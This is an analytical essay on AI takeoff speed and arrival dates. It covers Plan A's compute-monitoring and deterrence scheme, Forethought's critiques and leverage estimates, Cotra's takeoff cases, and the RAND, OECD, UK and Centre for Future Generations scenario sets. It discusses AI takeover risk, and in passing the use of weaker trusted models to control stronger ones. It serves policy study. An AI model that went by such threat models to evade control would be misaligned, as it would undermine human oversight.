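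The equipment for monitoring what a data centre computes would take another year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, and might then add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

AI companies would also have to publish their research, but not their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A joint body called the Consortium would decide which published algorithms were too dangerous to use. Publication should weaken the incentive to race, because competitors could copy a discovery immediately. It would also help outsiders judge safety. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that better safety decisions might make up for a slowdown that is several years shorter.

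Openness alone would not slow research enough. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators, according to a podcast host who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement.

Another reader doubted that they could. In his scenario, an Indian company improves its model with a technique it has only partly disclosed. An understaffed American safety agency notices months later, by which time companies elsewhere have copied the technique and the president is busy with other disputes. He thought regulation of this kind could slow progress in algorithms by at most a factor of two. At half speed, a one-year takeoff would last two years, so the plan's ten-year takeoff depends heavily on regulators doing much better.

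### What happens if the agreement fails

A known consequence of Plan A is that it builds up the kind of computing reserve that worried Altman in 2023. Chip makers keep expanding while governments restrict algorithms, so a country that broke the agreement would have far more computing power for its intelligence explosion than it would have had in 2030.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), a critique from a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, estimates how much faster that explosion would be. In Plan A, total computing power grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, and more slowly from 2034. It is about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. Plan A's authors estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. After *k* tenfold increases:

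speed-up = 5^*k*

Two tenfold increases in computing power would give a speed-up of 25, shortening a one-year explosion to about two weeks. Four would give a speed-up of 625, shortening it to less than a day. Kokotajlo's own figure is lower. He told the podcast that a failed deal might leave racers with 10 to 100 times the computing power they would otherwise have had, which implies a speed-up of 5 to 25.

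The figure for 2040 is less reliable because it applies the same multiplier across a ten-thousandfold increase. The time needed to train new models, which the August forecasts took into account, also limits how fast takeoff can be. But even two weeks would leave almost no time to respond.

A government that broke the deal could also immediately use every algorithm that companies had published and the Consortium had banned. More countries and companies would have enough computing power to do the same.

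To deter cheating, Plan A would have each side put its new computers where the other could destroy them. Almost all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement. If either side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's computers, which Kokotajlo hopes would put everyone roughly back where they were before the deal. But years of published research would remain, so any new race would start with better software.

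Forethought considers this threat hard to carry out. Detecting a violation could take days, and by then a fast takeoff might be over. The cheating side could also have copied its models elsewhere and prepared troops to defend its data centres.

The victim of a violation might not want to retaliate either. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres but would lose its own in return. Each country would keep a reserve of older chips matching its share before the deal, so retaliation would cut China's computing power from more than half of America's to about a tenth. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would, under this deal, discourage each side from punishing a violation.

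Forethought suggests letting AI destroy the data centres automatically when it detects cheating. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck both economies.

The critique tentatively prefers to start by freezing chip production and slowly improving software instead. One drawback is that software progress may lead companies to use models whose reasoning people cannot read, whereas more computing power lets them use large models that reason in readable text. New algorithms are also easier than chips to leak to a secret project. But if slow software progress proved unsafe, governments could switch to building more chips, while they would be reluctant to destroy valuable computers they had already built. This flexibility is a strong argument for starting with software, because nobody yet knows whether the verification system would work.

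### Rivals and lost benefits

Some critics expect danger from outside the big data centres. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted laws against sharing such work. One reply was that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it secretly, which would make the deal hard to keep. One of the authors added that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

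Another reader proposed dismantling the chip industry, so that a failed agreement would leave everyone 10 to 20 years from advanced AI. An author said this might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more in a world with few other chips. The reader answered that chips break down after about five years and that spies would probably find the project. *AI 2040* treats a much longer pause, which it calls Plan S, as a serious alternative. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team disagreed about covert projects while writing.

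Forethought points out that Plan A would let China catch up in algorithms and narrow its gap in computing power, leaving it much stronger if the deal collapsed. AI 2040 favors letting other countries catch up, partly to stop a few companies or one government from controlling all powerful AI. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

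Delaying superintelligence also delays whatever good it might do. Alexander replies that even with Plan A's slowdown, the world would grow faster than most optimists expect, with a cure for cancer by 2035. He concedes that if AI produces only modest innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters.

Forethought argues that if a shortage of computing power would otherwise prevent an intelligence explosion, building up vast amounts of computing power could make one possible. The plan is most valuable if takeoff would otherwise be very fast, and it could be harmful if takeoff would otherwise be slow. A government considering the plan would therefore need to forecast takeoff speed as well as arrival time.

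AI 2040 puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo estimates a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if they do.

### Other calls to slow down in 2026

Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow both countries, since Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. One proposal would let companies use at most 20 percent of their computing power for research and development, with the rest serving customers. The limit would delay arrival if Congress adopted it now, and would also lengthen takeoff if it stayed in force.

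Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for "an extra year or two", but the phrase doesn't specify when that time would be added. Adding two years before AI can automate its own research would delay arrival without necessarily slowing takeoff, while adding them afterward would lengthen a one-year takeoff to three years.

The title of the 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is similarly ambiguous, because "pacing" refers to speed, not a stage of development. A limit on the speed of progress delays arrival if it applies before the milestone and lengthens takeoff if it applies afterwards. Plan A is clearer on this point because it ties its longest pause to the ability level of top human experts.

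## Cotra and Forethought: fixing the arrival date or varying it

Whether a plan to slow takeoff is worthwhile depends on how fast takeoff would otherwise be, and people who agree on when AI will arrive can disagree widely about that speed. Ajeya Cotra explored this disagreement by fixing the arrival date and varying what happens afterward. Forethought instead varied the arrival date and let it determine takeoff speed.

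### One date and three futures

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She measures takeoff by how fast those fields then advance.

Cotra's unit is a year of progress at the average pace people have kept up over the past twenty years. By definition, these fields now make about one such year of progress per calendar year. If AI helped them do in one year what would have taken people fifty, the figure would be 50. She prefers this measure because "AGI" and "superintelligence" are vague, and it is hard to specify how intelligent a system is without naming what it can accomplish. Economic output would also work, but she thinks it adds complications her argument doesn't need.

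In Cotra's fast case, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely improves. The superhuman AI then takes months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. Three centuries of progress in three months would be a rate of 1,200 years of progress per year.

In Cotra's slow case, AI still improves AI, but the process speeds up only once machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI runs on. The world becomes unrecognisable within several years. A century of progress every two years, for example, would be a rate of 50 years of progress per year.

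Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI poses an extreme risk expect no takeoff at all. They think automated science might make research modestly faster or merely keep it from slowing down. The rate would stay close to 1 on her measure.

Before 2028, the slow case would look more dramatic than the fast one, because factories and laboratories would already be changing. In the fast case, someone watching only physical technology would see little change until the rate rose sharply, even though AI's cognitive abilities would be growing quickly but smoothly. The yardstick measures takeoff's effects outside AI companies, so a government that relied on it would get very little warning in the fast case, when it would need warning most.

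### Early dates without a takeoff

Ten years ago, Cotra writes, people argued about whether AGI was a century away or perhaps only twenty years. Now even many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI within ten years. She thinks they also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world, and that this explains most of their remaining disagreement with people who fear a catastrophe.

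In an early 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a panel at DealBook, a business event in New York. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and about seven of the ten panellists thought it would probably exist by 2030. Eight also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra questioned this, some of them backed away from that definition and said AGI more or less already existed.

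The panel supports Cotra's claim less clearly than it first appears to. If the panellists had a less capable AGI in mind, they may expect the AI she supposes for 2028 to arrive much later, and so disagree with her about arrival as well as takeoff. Fixing the date helps to separate the two disagreements. Someone who accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI does all the scientists' intellectual work in 2028, but still expects ordinary progress in 2030, disagrees with her about takeoff.

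Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, said that some thoughtful people expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth, while others expect growth to peak at 1,000 percent a year or more. Adding 0.3 points to 2 percent growth would shorten the economy's doubling time from about thirty-five years to about thirty. At 1,000 percent, the economy would double in less than four months.

Cotra traces the gap to two readings of economic history. Sceptics point out that leading economies have grown by about 2 percent a year for over a century, and that electricity, radio and computers produced no lasting acceleration. They think new technology is what keeps growth at 2 percent. People who expect a takeoff look further back, to around 3000 BC, when growth may have been about 0.1 percent a year. It rose because more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food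 supported more people. If AI and robots could do all the work of making more AI and robots, a similar loop could run much faster.

Each side also explains why it thinks the other is wrong. Sceptics say that people have predicted such booms before and overlooked the obstacles. Their opponents reply that each obstacle, when examined, might bring growth down from 1,000 percent but gives no reason to expect 2 percent, or even 10. Cotra says she leans towards the opponents' view.

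The fast-growing loop requires machines to take over physical work, and neither history settles whether they can. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra debates this with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. She thinks AI that can sustain itself without human labour is almost imminent, and he thinks it might never exist. Evidence about robots and factories is therefore more useful here than another forecast of when AI will match human experts.

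People with similar aims can also favor opposite policies because they expect different takeoff speeds. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that those who want to speed AI up often think its benefits would otherwise take 50 or 100 years to spread, and want that to take 35. Those who fear disaster may expect the upheaval to take one year, and want it to take ten.

### What a fixed date leaves out

Cotra fixed the date to make the cases easy to compare, although she thinks a slower takeoff probably goes with a later date. Her three cases are therefore not equally likely once the date is 2028. A forecaster might think fast and slow takeoffs equally likely overall, but give automated science a 30 percent chance of arriving in 2028 if takeoff is fast and a 10 percent chance if it is slow. If it does arrive in 2028, the odds of a fast takeoff become three to one. A reader who treats the three cases as equally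 plausible would underestimate the chance of the fast one.

Cotra's own forecast is later than the date in her example. She expects AI that outperforms top experts at any remote computer task to arrive in the early 2030s. She thinks that within perhaps a year or two after that, such AI could control enough machinery to build and repair the factories that make its chips.

### Forethought's three dates

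Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) was written to help people who want to reduce AI risk decide which arrival dates to plan for. The note considers arrival, meaning fully automated AI research and development, by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | A leading American company of today | Probably the United States, with a substantial chance of China | The United States and China about equally likely |
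| The world at arrival | Much like 2026, with little AI outside software | Has had a decade to get used to AI | Has had AI throughout the economy for some time |
| Takeoff | Rapid, and driven mainly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |

Forethought gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff after a later arrival. First, AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips, or making more chips. Improving software is the quickest of these and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff is more likely to depend on it. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult or expensive, both arrival and the takeoff after it will take longer.

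Davidson's model supports the difficulty argument, which is the stronger of the two. The software argument is less convincing because of the milestone Forethought chose. Fully automated AI research means that AI can improve its own software without human help, whether that happens in 2027 or 2045. Software progress might be slower in 2045 if researchers have already found most of the easy improvements, but the late date alone doesn't guarantee it.

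### What leverage means

Forethought defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy, assuming that AI arrives on a particular date. It leaves out how likely the date is, which a planner has to consider separately. A strategy can have impact by making an AI takeover less likely, or by making the future better if no takeover happens. The version of the note in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* puts the two together in a formula:

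leverage = (*P*ₓ − *P*ᵦ) × *K*ᵦ + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*ᵦ)

*P* is the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, and *K* is the value of the future if people avoid one. The subscript *b* marks the default outcome, and *x* marks the outcome after the best available action. Value runs from 0 for a future after an AI takeover to 1 for the best achievable future.

Suppose an action raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 60 to 65 percent and raises the value of the future from 0.20 to 0.22. The first term is 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.010, and the second is 0.65 × 0.02, or 0.013. The total leverage is 0.023.

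Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more when the future it saves is better. People who argue for focusing on early dates usually point out that few others are preparing for them and that takeover is more likely then. They tend to ignore *K*ᵦ, which may also depend on the date.

### The value of the future at each date

Two of the note's contributors, Mia and Will, estimated *K*ᵦ separately. They treated it as the chance of reaching a nearly ideal future and calculated it by multiplying four probabilities. Each is the chance that one condition in the table holds, given that the earlier ones do.

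| | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Society reflects well and lets groups with different values trade | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
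| Value of the future (*K*ᵦ) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, slightly above the 0.14 in the note, but 2045 is still the worst of her three dates.

Both contributors rate 2035 highest, though Mia's values are several times Will's. They rate an early arrival lower mainly because a fast takeoff could let a few people seize power. They rate a late arrival lower mainly because China is more likely to lead, and they think extreme concentration of power is more likely there than in the United States.

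The 2035 future is worth 29 percent more than the 2027 one on Mia's figures and 54 percent more on Will's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in a 2035 world should therefore prepare for 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in a 2027 world.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this condition, because few others would be ready by 2027. Donors probably don't, since there would be too little time to start projects and train people with their money, so Forethought favours dates around 2035 for them. It tentatively recommends 2045 to people trying to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover. Their work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely with a later arrival.

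The contributors warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made 2027 the most valuable date. They consider the method more important than the numbers.

### Reversing the link

Forethought's conclusions assume that a later arrival brings a slower takeoff. The AI Futures Model shows the same tendency, but Kokotajlo has doubted it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes one way delay could speed up takeoff. In its model, an AI lab at full speed takes 18 months to go from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that slows down or pauses reaches each later level of capability with more computing power.

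The paper models delay during takeoff, but a compute overhang can also build up before takeoff if governments hold AI back while chip makers keep expanding.

Forethought did not test its conclusions against the opposite assumption. The following test and its calculations are original to this reference. The test keeps the three arrival dates but makes takeoff slow after 2027 and fast after 2045, and leaves the 2035 takeoff unchanged.

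Mia's estimate for concentrated power shows how much the assumption matters. If the United States gains an overwhelming lead, she puts the risk of a coup there at 22 percent for 2027, 10 percent for 2035 and 7 percent for 2045. She attributes the decline partly to slower takeoff. The test swaps the figures for 2027 and 2045. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85 percent chance of such a lead and China a 10 percent chance, with a 50 percent risk of extreme concentration under China. The new risk is:

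0.85 × 0.07 + 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 0.11

The chance of avoiding extreme concentration rises from 76 to 89 percent, and the value of the 2027 future rises from 0.21 to about 0.25. The advantage of 2035 falls from 29 percent to roughly 11 percent. Also raising her estimate for good values from 57 to 64 percent would remove the remaining advantage, and that estimate depends partly on takeoff speed too.

The swap probably overstates the change, because she also expects a better-prepared world to have fewer coups. Another of her assumptions works in the opposite direction. She thinks a society that survives a fast takeoff has probably shown that it is competent, so it should reflect better afterwards. Survival would be weaker evidence of competence after a slow takeoff.

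Will's ranking is less sensitive to changes in his estimates. He puts the chance that any country gains an overwhelming lead at 90 percent for 2027, 75 percent for 2035 and 60 percent for 2045. Swapping the 2027 and 2045 figures cuts his estimate of the 2027 risk of extreme concentration by a third, from 19.9 to 13.3 percent, but the 2035 future is still worth over 40 percent more than the 2027 one.

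On both contributors' figures, the swap makes 2045 worse by roughly a tenth. That date already ranked last, mainly because of China's greater influence, which does not depend on takeoff speed.

### Which advice survives

The advice that experienced people should start work now still holds, but for a different reason. Forethought argues that they should hurry because an early takeoff leaves little time to act. With a slow takeoff after 2027, they might have less risk to remove, since governments would have time to respond. But people who were already experienced when AI arrived could work through several years of takeoff with help from human-level AI. They would need to spend less effort on emergency plans and more on building institutions that could learn during those years.

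The advice to donors holds only in part. A later date still gives donors more time to fund new organisations. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which many people working on AI risk come from, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If that continued, eight more years would multiply its resources by about two to six, whatever happened during takeoff.

Forethought's other reason for favouring 2035 was that a slower takeoff would give donors longer to hire AI researchers they could trust. Under the reversed assumption, an early arrival gives them that extra time instead. A donor would then want money ready to spend soon after an early arrival, but would need to spend it beforehand if a late arrival seemed likely. Under Forethought's assumption, the reserve would be most useful after a late arrival.

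The advice to prepare for 2045 when trying to improve the future is the most vulnerable to reversing the assumption. Forethought was unsure whether such work could achieve more at later dates, so the advice rests on humanity having a better chance of avoiding a takeover. More safety research and general knowledge would still help by 2045. But Forethought also expects a faster takeoff to be more dangerous, partly because developers would have less time to use weaker, trusted models to control stronger ones. These effects would work in opposite directions, and Forethought's estimates don't show which is larger.

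Some of its practical advice depends only on the arrival date. Supporting junior politicians, teaching students and building up AI safety research in China all take years to produce results, so they are more useful if AI arrives late. Shares in today's leading AI companies are a better investment if it arrives early, before rivals have time to overtake them.

### Bringing the odds back in

A person choosing what to work on also needs the probability of each date, which leverage does not include. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28 percent chance that AI matching top experts arrives in the current American presidential term, 35 percent in the next and 13 percent in the one after that, which includes 2035.

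On these odds, the current term deserves more attention than the term around 2035. Multiplying the probabilities by Mia's values gives 0.28 × 0.21, or about 0.059, for the current term and 0.13 × 0.27, or about 0.035, for the later one. With Will's values, the current term is also ahead, at 0.012 to 0.009. This calculation assumes that takeover risk is equally reducible in both periods, and Kokotajlo's milestone differs somewhat from Forethought's. Reversing the link between arrival and takeoff would strengthen the result, since it raises the value of an early arrival.

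Ord's own forecast is much broader, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80 percent range from three years to a hundred. He thinks governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but that people already working on AI risk may be betting too heavily on one. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value because AI could arrive before it finishes. It would still be worth doing if it could achieve ten times as much as a shorter project if it finished in time.

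How much such a project loses also depends on takeoff speed. If someone starts a five-year project in 2026 and AI arrives in 2027, a one-year takeoff would probably make the work useless before it was finished. With an eight-year takeoff, a new research field or a trained group of officials could still be useful for four years after the project finished in 2031. Long projects therefore lose less under the reversed assumption, because the worst case for them is an early arrival followed by a fast takeoff.

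## RAND, the OECD, the Centre for Future Generations and LEAP: scenario sets that grade overall pace

Ord and Forethought were advising people on choosing their own projects. Governments more often plan with a handful of scenarios from a policy institute, and officials need a set small enough to discuss in one meeting. Most institutes keep their sets small by ranking futures from slow to fast progress up to a fixed year, usually 2030. These sets then leave out takeoff or include it only in the fastest scenario.

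### RAND's three questions and four positions

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues begin by treating takeoff as a separate question. They use AGI mainly in a sense close to that of OpenAI's charter, and they trace disagreement about it to three "cruxes", or questions whose answers would change a forecast. The capability crux is whether present methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data, or whether new methods are needed. The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would change the economy. The takeoff crux is how quickly capability would rise after AI matches people at key cognitive tasks, and whether outsiders would notice in time to respond.

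They describe three views on takeoff. In the gradual view, AI speeds up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, so takeoff lasts years and people can watch it happen. In the rapid view, AI that does much of its own research compresses years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside one company before anyone outside sees an effect. In the "persistent bottleneck" view, shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight slow progress even after AI can do all AI research, and superintelligence might take another decade or more.

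Sarma and colleagues then condense expert opinion into four positions. Scaling maximalists think more computing power is nearly enough to reach AGI. Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning, the method behind today's systems, needs substantial additions, but disagree about how radical these must be. Economic sceptics doubt that AGI would change the economy quickly, whenever it comes.

| Position | When AGI arrives | Takeoff | Advice to policymakers |
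|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Compressed by AI-driven research | Invest urgently in safety and prepare for rapid social change |
| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Gradual | Build capacity steadily and monitor key indicators |
| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | 2050s or later | Too early to ask | Concentrate on narrow AI and avoid the cost of overpreparing |
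| Economic sceptic | Views vary, but economic transformation comes in the 2040s or later | May happen in laboratories without reaching the economy | Distinguish capability from impact and let labour policy respond to events |

Crossing the three arrival periods with the three views of takeoff gives nine combinations. The four positions fill only two of them.

| AGI arrives | Rapid takeoff | Gradual takeoff | Persistent bottlenecks |
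|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s to early 2030s | Scaling maximalist | None | None |
| Mid-2030s to 2040s | None | Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | None |
| 2050s or later | Left open | Left open | Left open |

Many people at OpenAI in 2023 considered early arrival with gradual takeoff the safest combination. Sarma and colleagues allow for it, writing that even forecasts as early as *AI 2027*'s may be consistent with gradual takeoff, because reaching AGI soon does not imply a discontinuous rise afterwards. This confuses a continuous takeoff with a long one. Capabilities in *AI 2027* rise without a sudden break, but they go from automated coding to superintelligence in only about a year, whereas a gradual takeoff in the RAND sense takes years. Sarma and colleagues also cite *AI 2027* as the most detailed public statement of scaling maximalism, the position they pair with a compressed takeoff.

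Late arrival with rapid takeoff is also missing, though Kokotajlo has thought it plausible because computing power would have accumulated by then. This combination would undermine the advice given for the mid-2030s. If AGI came in 2040 and superintelligence a year later, a government that had built capacity steadily would be well prepared in general but would have only months to act on what its monitoring found. The advice for the earliest dates also depends on takeoff speed. If AGI arrived in 2029 and superintelligence took until 2041, urgent safety work would still be sensible, but governments could regulate human-level systems after seeing them in use.

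No position combines early arrival with persistent bottlenecks, although the review describes the bottleneck view at length. The economic sceptic's position looks similar, but under it a laboratory could have superintelligence while the economy barely changed, whereas under the bottleneck view nobody would have it. That difference would matter a great deal to a defence ministry, since a single laboratory's system could affect security long before most firms used it.

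The positions also combine dates with opinions about methods. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, and the RAND team presents him as a leading advocate of a paradigm shift. Yet in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with some chance of much longer. A decade from 2024 is 2034, so his estimate overlaps the scaling maximalists' dates.

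The table groups published opinions and does not show how many experts hold each one. RAND's researchers had language models draft most of the review, then checked and revised it, and they describe it as a synthesis rather than new research. An empty cell therefore does not mean that nobody believes in that future. Sarma and colleagues call the four positions idealised points on a spectrum and expect individual experts to mix them.

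They think the positions are most useful for deciding what to watch. For takeoff, they would watch the share of AI research that AI does. They suggest that planners revise their assumptions about late arrival if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. These triggers give good warning of arrival but much weaker warning of a fast takeoff, because companies may need ever more automation just to keep progress at its present pace, according to the review. The companies also own the most informative records, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes.

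Another RAND publication, Matt Chessen and Swaptik Chowdhury's *Pivots and Pathways on the Road to Artificial General Intelligence Futures* (2025), keeps takeoff speed separate from arrival time. It proposes dimensions for comparing AGI futures once a planner has assumed an arrival date. According to Sarma and colleagues, these dimensions include takeoff speed, the centralisation of ownership and the primacy of governance. Cotra's design similarly fixed a date and varied what came next. A planner could take the late 2020s from the first row of the RAND table and still plan for a slow takeoff.

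RAND has some evidence that such assumptions change decisions. In war games held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with mostly wealthy members, published a scenario set built on one scale of progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) describes four possible states of AI in mid-2030, based on information available up to October 2025, and assigns them no probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four, and the experts they consulted agreed. The OECD says the paper contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review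 for governments.

| Scenario | AI in mid-2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Is about as capable as in 2025 and needs detailed prompting and checking |
| Progress Slows | Does well-scoped tasks that would take a person hours or days |
| Progress Continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month |
| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, though robots still largely lag behind people |

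The scenarios include numerical estimates for some tasks, extrapolated from METR's measurements of task length. In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 succeeds more than half the time on software tasks that take an expert four hours, assuming that task lengths double once more and then stop growing. In Progress Slows, the figure is two days, because each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before.

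The length of software tasks that AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months. If each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before, the next ones last roughly 9, 12, 15 and 20 months. Four doublings fit between October 2025 and mid-2030, compared with eight at the old pace, so task lengths grow 16-fold instead of 256-fold.

The AI Futures Project's takeoff forecasts use the same kind of ratio between one doubling and the next, called *b* earlier. The ratio is 1.3 in the OECD's Progress Slows scenario and about 0.7 in *AI 2027*. But the OECD figure describes the years before mid-2030, and AI in that scenario has not reached human level by then. A ratio of 1.3 before AGI delays its arrival but does not determine whether doublings would lengthen or shorten afterwards.

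The numbers also differ widely between kinds of work. In Progress Slows, AI can solve mathematics problems that take an expert 17 days, but can handle only three-hour computer-use tasks and one-hour web-navigation tasks. Since AGI needs competence at nearly everything, its arrival date would depend on the slowest of these abilities to improve rather than the fastest.

AI reaches human level in all areas only in the Progress Accelerates scenario. Hobbs and colleagues give each scenario two variants, which here are AGI and superintelligence. This describes the top of the range in more detail than most sets do, but each variant is still a snapshot of mid-2030 that different combinations of arrival time and takeoff speed can produce.

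| AGI arrives | Length of takeoff | State of AI in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 5 years | AGI |
| Early 2030 | 1 year | AGI |
| Mid-2028 | 1 year | Superintelligence |

The futures in the first two rows reach superintelligence about a year and a half apart, in mid-2032 and early 2031. By mid-2030, governments would have spent three years with human-level AI in one future and a few months in the other.

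The OECD set's main scale cannot measure takeoff either. It scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity and robotic intelligence. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on every ability. In the Progress Slows scenario, they gain a point by 2030 in language, social interaction, problem solving and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own reasoning. A score of 5 means roughly human-level performance, which is where Bostrom's takeoff begins, so a system that reasons as well as a person gets the same score as one that reasons a thousand times better.

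The causes of fast progress matter for what happens after 2030. Hobbs and colleagues think the Progress Accelerates scenario could come from larger training runs, breakthroughs in algorithms and AI's growing help with software engineering. Only the last is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and the evidence on it was mixed when they wrote. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with coding assistants completed 26 percent more tasks, while in a METR trial experienced developers took about 20 percent longer with AI tools. Those trials used much weaker tools than those available in late 2026.

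Growth in training runs may meet limits soon after the scenarios end. The OECD paper cites an estimate that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, but that electricity shortages would begin to restrict growth at about that time. In a world that fits the Progress Accelerates scenario in mid-2030, progress could slow just after 2030 if spending on computing had driven the acceleration, or speed up further if AI's own research had driven it.

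### "Take-Off" as a level reached by 2030

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses "take-off" for a position on a pace scale. It groups five scenarios into three trajectories, according to whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. It defines each trajectory by what AI can do in that year.

| Trajectory | What AI can do in 2030 | Scenarios |
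|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Continued | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Taken off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

AGI arrives by 2030 in both the second and third trajectories under a lower definition, close to the one in OpenAI's charter, but only in the third if AGI has to match top experts.

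In either case, Take-Off describes an early arrival. If AI overtakes experts in 2028 and improves only slightly over the next ten years, that future belongs in Take-Off, although its takeoff in Bostrom's sense has hardly begun. If AI instead matches most people in 2030, overtakes experts in 2032 and becomes superintelligent six months later, that future belongs in the middle trajectory, alongside the scenario in which labour markets adapt and people stay involved in most work. Take-Off is therefore the wrong scenario for an official preparing for a sudden rise in capability.

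The slower trajectories have two scenarios each, so officials can compare different outcomes at a similar level of capability. In Slow Burn, for instance, few firms adopt AI, and security measures contain most harms, while wide adoption in Open Frontier causes serious disruption. Take-Off, the only scenario in its trajectory, combines the fastest progress with misaligned systems, a race between developers and weak international cooperation. Officials therefore cannot see which of its dangers come from speed and which from weak cooperation.

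The set does separate other variables that people often confuse. It treats AI capability, adoption and job losses as different uncertainties, alongside security, global cooperation and who controls the technology. The 2026 edition split job losses from adoption after reviewers' comments, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. The same reasoning would favour separating the date at which AI overtakes experts from how fast it improves afterwards.

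### Fast and gradual at the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, uses two variables in *The future of AI*: the pace of progress, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. Progress is "fast" if AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, and "gradual" if progress plateaus and gives way to narrower systems for particular uses. Together the variables yield five scenarios with two endings each. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) arrived at the set by consulting experts and working through combinations of parameters.

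The Centre for Future Generations calls a scenario "gradual" when AI never reaches general-purpose autonomy during the story, whereas RAND's review uses "gradual takeoff" to mean that AI reaches human level and then improves over several years. Readers could easily mistake the Centre's gradual scenarios for examples of RAND's gradual takeoff, but takeoff has not started in them.

The definition of "fast" combines the arrival of general-purpose AI with one particular cause, the automation of AI research. Neither end of the axis fits a world in which companies reach general-purpose AI mainly by building larger computers and AI research speeds up only later, or one in which AI automates most research but then runs into RAND's persistent bottlenecks.

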